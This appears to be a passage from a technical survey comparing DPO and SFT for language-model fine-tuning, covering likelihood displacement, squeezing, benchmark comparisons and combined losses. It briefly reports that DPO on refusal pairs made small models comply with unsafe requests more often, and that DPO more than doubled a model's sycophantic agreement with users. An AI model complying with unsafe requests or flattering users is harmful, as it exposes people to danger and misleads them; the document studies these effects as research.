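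The sum on the right is the probability that two answers sampled from the policy are identical, so it is large when the policy concentrates on a few answers. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, the sum is 0.81. Pushing down the token at 0.01 raises only the token at 0.90 and lowers the two in between. Pushing down the token at 0.90 raises the other three.

Ren and Sutherland prove that the most probable alternative always gains probability. They also say that squeezing is worse when the policy is more peaked and when the loser is less probable, and both follow from the condition above. DPO often uses off-policy pairs, which people or other models wrote, so both answers may be very improbable under the policy before training begins.

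In their DPO runs, the winners, the losers and every other kind of answer they tracked lost probability. To find out what gained, they summed the log-probabilities of the most probable next token at each position in the winners. This sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, a larger rise than the winners' own log-probability had shown during SFT, from −130 to −90.

The model predicts each of these top tokens from the winner's preceding words, not from the previous top token, so together they do not form a text that the model would write. The measurement shows that the policy became much more certain at each position, but not which complete answers became more probable. Ren and Sutherland also tested the mechanism by running SFT on both winners and losers before DPO, which made the losers more probable when DPO began. As they had predicted, other answers then lost probability more slowly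 during DPO.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* later reproduced their five basic cases in a plain softmax model, which confirms that squeezing does not depend on language or a deep network. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, describe the same problem in models that take images as well as text. Their method gives the loser's term less weight when the loser is already improbable. On COCO, an image-captioning benchmark, it scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, versus 136.9 for DPO and 136.5 for SFT. The method also changes the SFT stage, so reduced squeezing may not account for the whole gain, although they attribute most of it to the new weighting based on their ablations.

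*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the argument to reinforcement learning. It considers a step that lowers a wrong token's probability rather than its log-probability. The push on another token's logit is then proportional to the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so it almost disappears when the wrong token is rare. DPO lowers a log-probability, so its push does not shrink in this way.

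Sampling the losers from the policy can provide similar protection. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand will be a sampled loser only about once in a thousand draws. This is one reason to expect less squeezing with on-policy pairs, for which Yan and colleagues found milder effects.

### When the reference model already matches the winners

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, give a separate argument for why winners fall. Developers often run SFT on the winners before DPO. Suppose that this SFT works perfectly, so that the reference model's distribution is the same as the winners' distribution. Then

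average over winners of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The left-hand side is the winners' average implicit reward divided by β. It starts at zero, and any change in the policy's distribution makes it fall, because a KL divergence is never negative.

For example, suppose two answers each make up half of the winners, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If DPO changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, one log-probability rises by 0.182 and the other falls by 0.223, so their average falls by 0.020. No other probabilities would raise the average, because SFT has already maximized it.

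Experiments fit this argument. When a model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained with SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both winners and losers declined. Ren and Sutherland confirmed that the decline is steeper after a longer SFT stage.

The argument concerns only the average over winners, so individual winners can still rise. The average can also rise if SFT stops before the reference model matches the winners. Nor does the argument explain a large fall. In the example, moving a tenth of the probability from one answer to the other lowered the winners' average log-probability by only 0.020, whereas it fell by 11.90 in the Pythia-410M run described earlier. The KL identity can describe a fall of that size, but shared weights or squeezing would have to explain why the policy moved so far.

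### Preferring "No" to "Never"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement". It means that the winners' average log-probability falls while the preference loss improves. To rule out complications such as shared wording, they trained on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the models on the preferred tokens for one epoch of SFT. The probabilities below show the largest fall during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

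| Model | Preference | Winner's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | a variant of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of No, but also yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of Yes |
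| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

The variants are tokens that differ only in capitalization or a leading space. Because SFT had already made most of the winners very probable, the KL argument predicts some decline, but not a fall from 0.99 to 0.03. Razin and colleagues also found similar effects in models that had not undergone SFT.

The result also seems to contradict a theorem by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, which implies that a single-token winner's probability rises if the policy starts by giving several tokens equal probability. In their theorem, training changes only the network's last layer, which has a vector of weights for each token, called its unembedding. Razin and colleagues also let training change the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes from the text so far. A token's logit is the dot product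 of its unembedding and the hidden state.

These unembeddings correspond to the features in the four-completion example. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between their unembeddings. The subtraction cancels much of what the two words share, including any component for negation, and what remains may point towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove that, apart from a change common to all the other tokens, each one gains in proportion to how closely its unembedding aligns with that difference. Likewise, C gained probability because it had more of the feature that distinguished A from B.

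For longer answers, they propose a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the hidden states along each answer to get h_w for the winner and h_l for the loser, and then computes

CHES = h_w·h_l − ‖h_w‖²

The score has the same form as g_w·g_l − ‖g_w‖², the amount by which a DPO step lowers the winner's log-probability, but it uses hidden states instead of gradients. A high score therefore predicts that the winner's log-probability will fall.

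To test the score, they selected groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five score levels, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. With all three models, the winners' probability fell further as the score increased, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the outcome, although earlier work had linked it to falling winner probability.

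The score partly reflects length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99 per cent of the dot products between hidden states were positive, so a loser longer than its winner tends to raise the score. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much of the score's success comes from similarity in meaning.

### When a falling winner does harm

A drop in the winner's probability is harmless if that probability goes to equally good answers, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". It can even be an improvement if the winner was a poor answer. The KL argument also implies that a drop can be an improvement, because once the policy matches the winners, it can improve only by making some of them less probable on average. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success on general benchmarks that the displacement is often harmless there.

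A drop in the winner's probability is more worrying when the winner is close to ideal and most alternatives are worse. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues give the examples of mathematics and code, where the winner may be a correct human solution. A developer would want such an answer to become more probable, or at least no less probable.

Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often, but both models ended up refusing less often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a refusal always beat an answer that complied. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the winner. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70 per cent of the pairs compared one refusal with another. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.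 Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training set.

Training the models to prefer one refusal over another made them comply more often, just as training on a preference for "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". Training on pairs of two complying answers also reduced refusals. Both answers in every pair came from the model being trained, so on-policy data did not prevent the problem.

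The drop disappeared when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. These pairs were more likely to contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. The models were small and the training had only one goal, so the size of the drop may not be the same for a larger model with a more varied dataset.

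*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero and looks for changes to the objective that would prevent it. *ACPO* (2026) aims to counteract the same problem in models that take images and text.

The DPO loss can be the same whether displacement is harmless or harmful, as the earlier pair of policies showed. To tell which has happened, a developer would have to look at the answers the model generates. After the DPO step with shared features, 85 per cent of them would be C.

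## What DPO gains or loses against SFT on the same chosen completions

Comparing released models reveals little about whether DPO works better than SFT. Developers usually run SFT first and DPO afterwards, with different prompts and answers, so a higher score after DPO may only mean that the DPO data contained better answers. A fairer test trains one copy of a model by SFT on the chosen completions in a preference dataset, and another copy by DPO on the full pairs. The prompts and chosen completions are the same for both copies, so any difference comes from the rejected completions and the way DPO uses them.

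Comparing DPO with SFT on the same chosen completions cannot separate the effect of the rejected completions from that of the rest of the DPO loss, which also includes β and the reference model. To isolate the effect of the rejected completions, an experimenter has to keep the DPO loss and either change those completions or swap the chosen and rejected labels. The score before training also matters, because DPO can score higher than SFT only because SFT made the model worse. Each method also needs settings that suit it, and many comparisons don't meet this requirement.

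Rafailov and colleagues made an early comparison in 2023, using summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, while SFT on the preferred summaries barely improved the starting model. Training on the rejected summaries as well evidently helped, but one task is not enough to tell when to expect this.

### Winners that are weaker than the model

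Geng and colleagues tested the case where SFT should do worst. They took UltraFeedback and removed all answers from models that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They trained two Llama models on the rest. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SFT on the winners | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
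| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO scored 8.4 points higher than SFT on the larger model, but 7.8 of those points came from SFT lowering the model's score and only 0.6 from DPO raising it. The theory predicts this drop because the demonstrations came from weaker models. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT lowered the larger model's score from 24.9 to 8.9, whereas DPO raised it to 26.3.

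In a second experiment, the chosen completions were exactly as good as the model because Llama 3.1 8B wrote them itself, answering 50,000 prompts by always picking its most probable next token. Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected completions. Geng and colleagues also ran DPO with the chosen and rejected labels swapped.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
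| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

Another random seed might erase a gain of 0.4 points. Still, DPO with the correct labels improved seven of the eight benchmarks, and reversing the labels lowered the average, so it seems to matter which completion is labeled as preferred. Half of the net gain came from IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions about format and length.

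The model lost 1.2 points after SFT even though it was imitating its own answers. It trained on its most likely answers, so SFT concentrated its probability on them even more. With random samples of its own answers, the SFT updates would have averaged out to zero. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model overfit at the expense of broader abilities. Some of the damage in the first experiment may therefore come from additional SFT itself rather than from the weakness of the answers.

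### Replacing GPT-4o with two small models

The same group then tried weak pairs in the full training recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. To make the original preference data, the developers had strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answer 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, an 8-billion-parameter version that had been through SFT. They replaced every winner with an answer from one small model and every loser with an answer from a smaller one, without using a judge to check the pairs.

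| Pairs for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the winners | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| original Tülu 3 pairs | several models | 63.0 |

Averaged over eleven benchmarks, the best small-model pairs matched the original data, even though GPT-4o rated the original winners higher, at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 3.98. The small difference between their averages comes nearly all from AlpacaEval 2. The recipe also worked on OLMo 2, another open model, where it raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the developers' own preference data.

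Qwen 2.5 3B was weak only in the sense that its average score was about the same as the starting model's. It was ahead on seven of the eleven benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems, where it scored 63.1 and the starting model 31.2. DPO raised the trained model's scores by an average of 8.1 points on those seven benchmarks and 2.6 on the other four, where it had started ahead of Qwen. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning the strengths of the chosen completions, which SFT can also do.

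Other results are harder to explain that way. On IFEval, the model's score rose from 71.3 to 78.6 with winners written by a model that scored 64.0. On AlpacaEval 2, it reached 36.1, about twice Qwen's 17.8. The Llama pairs raised its GSM8K score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the model that wrote the winners scored 75.7. SFT on the same winners lowered the GSM8K score.

Geng and colleagues also ran SFT on answers from Qwen models of different sizes. SFT helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than the starting model, and it helped more with stronger Qwen models. But SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model improved the starting model less than DPO did with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter one.

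That comparison favours DPO in two ways. For each source of winners, Geng and colleagues tried several sources of losers and reported the best result, whereas SFT doesn't use losers and so had no such choice. The starting model had also already trained on strong demonstrations, some from GPT-4o, so more SFT had less to teach it, as they acknowledge. The experiment is good evidence about adding DPO to a well-trained SFT model, but much weaker evidence about which method would do more for a model trained with neither.

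### Winners that are stronger than the model

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint but mostly used better winners. They collected five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. Besides the test with freshly sampled losers described earlier, their results can be used to compare SFT with ordinary DPO on the same winners, the best answers to about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

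| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SFT came within a point of DPO trained with the worst rejected completions. When the rejected completions were almost as good as the chosen ones, DPO did worse than SFT on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly worse on GSM8K. On MMLU and IFEval, DPO raised the model's scores, while SFT lowered them slightly.

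On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset of about 4,600 prompts, DPO with the worst rejected completions again beat SFT, by 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.4 on MMLU. Both methods lowered the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, to 72.3 with DPO and 71.5 with SFT.

### The quality of the winner or the size of the gap

Based on their experiments, the two groups give nearly opposite advice. Pan and colleagues conclude that developers should look for better chosen completions and that the rejected ones matter little. Geng and colleagues conclude that the chosen completions need only be about as good as the model's own, and that beyond that point the result depends largely on the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected completions.

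Pan and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from six sets of UltraFeedback pairs. The quality scores below come from their reward model, and a less negative score means a better answer.

| Average score of the winners | Average gap to the losers | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
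| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Better chosen completions gave better results, whatever the quality gap between chosen and rejected completions. When only the rejected completions changed, a wider gap added 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. With similar gaps, better chosen completions added 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small.

Winner quality and the gap varied by different amounts, but this does not explain the result. Each one-point improvement in the winners on the reward model's scale added between 2.3 and 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, while making the losers one point worse added between 0.3 and 0.9. When the winners improved and the gap stayed constant, the losers improved too, so good losers did no visible harm here.

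Geng and colleagues varied both quantities by pairing Qwen models of seven sizes in all 21 combinations, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen completion. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The average benchmark score after DPO rose with the gap between the paired models' scores until that gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. Once the chosen completions were as good as the starting model's own answers, improving them further added little.

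Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark, since the gains of 7.1 to 8.7 points are all on AlpacaEval 2. The larger UltraFeedback experiment, with its five quality levels, gives a more balanced picture:

| Change in the UltraFeedback pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| better winners (low to best), worst losers | +10.7 | +2.9 |
| worse losers (high to worst), best winners | +2.9 | +2.2 |

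On the other four benchmarks, the rejected completions mattered almost as much as the chosen ones. In Geng and colleagues' average over eleven benchmarks, a change of 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 would move the average by only about one point. A reward model selected Pan and colleagues' chosen completions, and GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2, so both may score some of the same features highly. But the benchmark can't fully explain why the chosen completions mattered more. On Open Assistant 2, they mattered much more on every measure, and the same changes to the chosen and rejected completions added 2.4 and 0.3 points, respectively, to the average of the other four benchmarks.

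The studies also cover different ranges of quality. Geng and colleagues found that winners from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a much weaker model than the starting one, gave a smaller gain than expected from the gap alone. Many of Pan and colleagues' low-quality winners were probably also below the starting model's level. When they paired low-quality winners with the worst losers on Open Assistant 2, the average of the four benchmarks fell from 65.0 before training to 63.1, mainly because of IFEval. Very weak winners therefore hurt DPO's results in both studies. If most of Pan and colleagues' gaps were also past the point where Geng and colleagues' curve levels off, widening them further would probably do little.

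Nobody can check this directly, because one group measured quality with GPT-4o and the other with a reward model on a different scale. Scoring the starting model's answers with both judges would show how much the two ranges overlap.

Pan and colleagues' claim that the quality of the winners limits what DPO can reach does conflict with Geng and colleagues' results. Both studies started from the same checkpoint. Geng and colleagues reached 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 with winners from a model that scored 17.8, while Pan and colleagues' DPO model scored 36.5 with the best of five answers as the winner and the worst as the loser. The datasets differ in size and prompts, so the near tie is partly luck, but Geng and colleagues' model still scored about twice as high as the model that wrote its winners, so its performance was not limited to that model's level.

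DPO can make a model worse when both answers in a pair are very strong, as happened in two of Geng and colleagues' 21 datasets. The winners came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and the losers from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter versions. The log-probabilities of winners and losers both fell during training, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than what the model writes, because training then moves the model away from the good behaviour in both.

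The strength of the winners alone cannot be the cause, since DPO with the same winners helped when the losers came from much smaller models. A small gap between winners and losers may also have been necessary. SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers improved the starting model, so in these two cases SFT beat DPO on the same winners.

### A tie that the algebra nearly guarantees

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, compared the methods by training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They had about 283,000 training examples, and for DPO they used the correct label as the chosen completion and the incorrect one as the rejected completion. SFT alone reached 89.87 per cent accuracy and DPO alone 89.46 per cent, a difference of about 166 answers on the 40,430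 development examples, which they kept out of training and used to choose between models. Each figure comes from a single run, and Feng and Yang do not treat the difference as statistically significant.

They explain the similarity by noting that the preference signal closely resembles the supervised one. The formulas make a stronger point. A small classifier on top of GPT-2 chooses between just two labels, whose probabilities add up to one. If z is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one, then

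- SFT loss = −log p(correct) = −log σ(z)
- DPO loss, as they write it = −log σ(βz)

With β = 1, the two losses are identical. Feng and Yang used 0.2, which changes how quickly the gradient shrinks but not which label it favours. The rejected label adds no information, because the correct label determines it. Their formula leaves out the reference model, so this is not DPO in the usual sense.

They tried β values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and several learning rates, and the choice of β changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points. But all of these trials started from a model that had already been through SFT. The DPO-only run reused the best settings from them, which may not be best for a model that still has to learn the task. We should expect a near tie here, and it is almost no evidence about tasks where a prompt has many possible answers.

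### Filling gaps in code

DPO falls furthest behind SFT on code infilling, where a model sees the code before and after a gap and must fill it in. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, built about 100,000 pairs from public code in eight programming languages. In each pair, the chosen completion is the developer's code, and the rejected one is a version in which a strong OpenAI model invented something plausible, such as a nonexistent method or argument.

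The comparison used two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, which were trained and then tested on Delulu, a benchmark of 1,950 gaps in code. Each score is the percentage of gaps that a model filled exactly as the developer had. The comparison also includes ORPO, another preference method, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss.

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
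| 7 billion parameters | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 | 62.4 |

DPO did not merely fail to help; it ruined models that had been fairly good at the task.

One of the two explanations Erfanian and colleagues give is that they had selected their examples for difficulty, so the winners, which were all that the SFT run trained on, already contained most of the useful information. That cannot be right for this comparison, because they did not select the 100,000 pairs by difficulty. They measured difficulty by counting how many of three judge models took the invented code for correct, but used this measure only in a separate experiment.

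Their other explanation is that DPO does not teach a model where to stop. SFT trains on completions that end exactly at the end of the gap, whereas DPO can widen the margin even if the model keeps writing past that point. They tested this by cutting every completion to the correct number of lines. This helped less than the explanation suggests, raising the larger DPO model's score from 24.2 to 25.8, still 36 points behind SFT.

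The cut leaves any extra text on the last line, and that text alone prevents an exact match, so the explanation may hold for more cases than this test shows. The similarity between the model's text and the developer's, a less strict measure, rose from 0.36 to 0.62 after the cut, compared with 0.85 for SFT. The DPO model writes too much, and much of what it writes inside the gap is also wrong.

The collapse may also come from how they built the pairs. A winner and its loser usually differ in only one name or argument and share everything else, including the point where the completion ends. DPO pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and these pushes largely cancel on the shared text, so training does little to teach it. Shared wording is also one of the conditions in which DPO can lower the winner's probability. ORPO used the same losers and did not collapse, and its SFT term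 raises the probability of the whole winner, including its ending. Tracking the winners' log-probabilities during the DPO runs would test this explanation.

The comparison was probably also unfair to DPO. The paper lists a learning rate and a batch size among its training settings, but neither β nor a reference model. It reports computing time for four completed DPO and ORPO runs, one per method at each of the two model sizes, so these runs can't have included a search over β. The earlier experiments on Mistral and Tulu 2 showed that the choice of β can determine whether DPO produces a good model or unusable output. The result is a good reason not to run DPO on such pairs with untested settings, but it doesn't show that tuned DPO would fail.

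Nor did DPO lose everywhere. On a separate infilling benchmark for Python, the smaller DPO model beat the SFT model in all three parts:

| Part of the benchmark | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| single line | 52.4 | 51.8 | 52.4 |
| several lines | 27.1 | 11.0 | 19.5 |
| random span | 41.7 | 41.7 | 47.2 |

Erfanian and colleagues attribute the small model's fall from 27.1 to 11.0 under SFT to the training data, in which nearly all completions are short, typically one line. The model learned to write short completions everywhere. The larger SFT model did not have this problem and improved from 16.1 to 22.9 on the same part.

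### The choice of demonstrations

A weak set of demonstrations can make any preference method look good. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on the choice of demonstrations. Its benchmark puts prompts that ask for nearly the same thing into groups of ten. One group, for example, might include requests for a blog post of at least 400 words and for one of around 450. A model gets credit for a group only if it follows the instructions in all ten.

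They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on two datasets. With Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, its benchmark score fell slightly as training went on. With prompts similar to the benchmark's and answers from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed a check, the score rose steadily and exceeded 45 per cent after 200 steps. Llama 3.3 70B was the best open model on the benchmark, with a score of 71.0, so these chosen completions came from a stronger model than the one being trained.

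Dong and colleagues changed the prompts and the source of the answers at the same time, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. It does show that SFT can improve fine control over format when the demonstrations suit the task. To show that a preference method has an advantage on such a task, researchers should test whether it beats SFT on these demonstrations rather than SFT on Alpaca.

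### When the loser has helped

Rejected completions help most clearly when the chosen ones are about as good as the model's own. The model then learns little from SFT and may get worse, while DPO can still improve its answers by using the difference between chosen and rejected completions. If the chosen completions are much better than the model's own, SFT alone can achieve most of the gain, at least on AlpacaEval 2. Rejected completions can still help on other benchmarks, provided they are clearly worse than the chosen ones. Chosen completions far below the model's level are risky for either method.

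The contrast between chosen and rejected completions must be informative, but some pairs can be mislabeled. When Geng and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels for their best dataset, the average score was 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the cruder rule of always preferring the larger model's answer. Errors in individual pairs can cancel out over a large dataset if the winners are better on average.

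The specific mistakes in the rejected completions may matter more than the completions' overall quality. Pan and colleagues mixed in rejected completions that the model itself had written. When these made up 10 per cent of the data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, although the average quality of the chosen completions had not changed. Changing the quality of the rejected completions never had as large an effect. A plausible reason is that a model's own answers contain the mistakes it tends to make. The benefit was smaller when the chosen completions were low-quality (25.8 to 27.7), and raising the share to 20 per cent did not help further. With the better chosen completions, the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points.

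How much drift is acceptable also depends on the task. A chat answer can become longer or change its wording and still please a judge, but in code infilling, one extra word after the right answer makes it wrong. DPO leaves the model free to write something that appears in no pair, so it is riskiest on tasks with one exact answer and a fixed stopping point. All the large gains from rejected completions described here come from general-purpose assistants, where many different answers are acceptable.

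## Using SFT and DPO together

Developers usually run SFT first and DPO second, because DPO is bad at teaching a model to do something it almost never does. The ideal DPO policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by some factor and rescales, so a very improbable completion needs an enormous factor to become likely.

Suppose the pretrained model completes "What is the capital of France?" with another question 99.9% of the time and with "Paris" and "Lyon" 0.05% of the time each, and that each completion has its own logit. The table shows the effect of four steps, with β = 0.1 for DPO and step sizes chosen so that each method's first update raises the logit of "Paris" by about 1.

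| | Another question | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| SFT on "Paris" | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.011 |
| DPO, "Paris" over "Lyon" | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.00002 |

The DPO model prefers Paris to Lyon by about a thousand to one, but it still replies with a question 98 per cent of the time. The contrast would probably be sharper in a real network, because "Paris" and "Lyon" are both answers, and the subtraction in the DPO gradient cancels much of what they share, including the format.

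SFT before DPO can also weaken the squeezing effect by making the losers more probable. Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the winners when no suitable SFT model exists. But SFT can also be too strong, since DPO gave better results when the SFT learning rate was lower.

### Shortening or skipping SFT

Feng and Yang varied the length of the SFT stage in their experiment on duplicate Quora questions.

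| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

The full sequence scored highest, but it got only about 70 more answers right than SFT alone. The task also has just two possible labels, so the model has no answer format to learn, which makes the result a poor guide to whether a chatbot could do without SFT.

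### SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning

The developers of Olmo 3 follow SFT and DPO with a third stage, reinforcement learning (RL), in which rewards come mostly from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without the DPO stage.

| Stages | Average over ten benchmarks |
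|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 |

The developers conclude that DPO gives RL a better starting point. They also write that RL brings greater improvements after DPO than directly after SFT, but these averages don't support that. RL added 1.4 points to the DPO model and 1.8 to the SFT model. The DPO model still finished ahead because it kept most of its initial lead. Each figure comes from one run, although the largest difference, 50.2 against 42.7 on a set of difficult science questions, is well outside the usual variation.

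The DPO model's outputs were less varied than the SFT model's, which could hurt RL because RL can only reward a correct answer that the model sometimes gives. But with up to 32 attempts at each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, the DPO model solved more problems at least once than the SFT model did. DPO also helped at a point where further SFT on the same chosen completions lowered a development model's average from 70.3 to 64.5.

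During DPO, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while the AIME score was still rising. The developers therefore treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune, like the learning rate. For the Instruct models, they also removed chat pairs whose two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered some scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but led to a better model after RL.

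These averages don't measure sycophancy, which DPO can increase. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in to the user's opinion more than twice as often after DPO, and RL did not undo the change.

### Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss

Developers can also combine the two losses in one stage:

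L = L_DPO − α × (average over pairs of log π(winner | x))

The number α sets the strength of the SFT term. Writing w for the DPO weight σ(−margin), a gradient step on one pair now moves the model's weights in the direction

(βw + α) ∇ log π(winner | x) − βw ∇ log π(loser | x)

The push away from the loser is the same as before, but the push towards the winner is larger. Because α is constant, the push towards the winner also no longer fades to zero as the margin grows.

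In the example of the four replies to the professor, a DPO step lowered the winner's probability because A and B shared so much. The next table shows the same step with an SFT push added.

| | A (winner) | B (loser) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| DPO alone | 0.077 | 0.057 | 0.852 | 0.014 |
| DPO with α = βw | 0.271 | 0.221 | 0.497 | 0.011 |
| DPO with α = 2βw | 0.452 | 0.406 | 0.137 | 0.004 |

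With α = βw, the winner, A, gains probability, but so does C, the long apology that ignores the assignment. Doubling α stops C's probability from rising. B then keeps its probability as well, because SFT on A raises the probability of what A and B have in common.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues tested the combined loss in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). They had Llama-2-70B-Chat generate several solutions to each training problem, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. Before training, the model solved 55.6 per cent of the GSM8K test problems. One round of DPO raised this to 61.8 per cent, and one round with the SFT term added raised it to 73.1 per cent. Four rounds with the SFT term, each with new samples, raised it to 81.6 per cent. The SFT term makes the preferred solutions more probable, which was desirable here because they were correct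 and in the model's own style.

Meta's developers used the same kind of term for Llama 3, with α = 0.2. They also left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, out of the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both the preferred and rejected answers, and training on them had produced models that repeated themselves or stopped abruptly.

The effect of α depends on whether the SFT term is a sum over tokens or an average. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking DPO* that with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT part of the winner's push is at least ten times the DPO part. This is true when the term is a sum, but Pang and colleagues divide the winner's log-probability by its length. For an answer of 200 tokens, the SFT part then starts at 0.005 and the DPO part at 0.05, and the SFT part becomes larger only when the margin passes about 2.9.

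The added SFT term, like SFT alone, keeps raising the winner's probability until it is close to 1. Cho and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. The combined loss drove the winners' probability towards 1 and took the model far from the reference. A hundred epochs is extreme, but the effect is in the direction expected from the gradient. The SFT term also brings back the risk that the model learns to imitate winners that are worse than its own responses.

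### Other ways to protect the winner

Several other losses balance the two pushes differently. The table omits the factor βw that they all share, where w is calculated from each loss's own margin.

| Loss | Push towards the winner | Push away from the loser |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 1 + α/(βw) | 1 |
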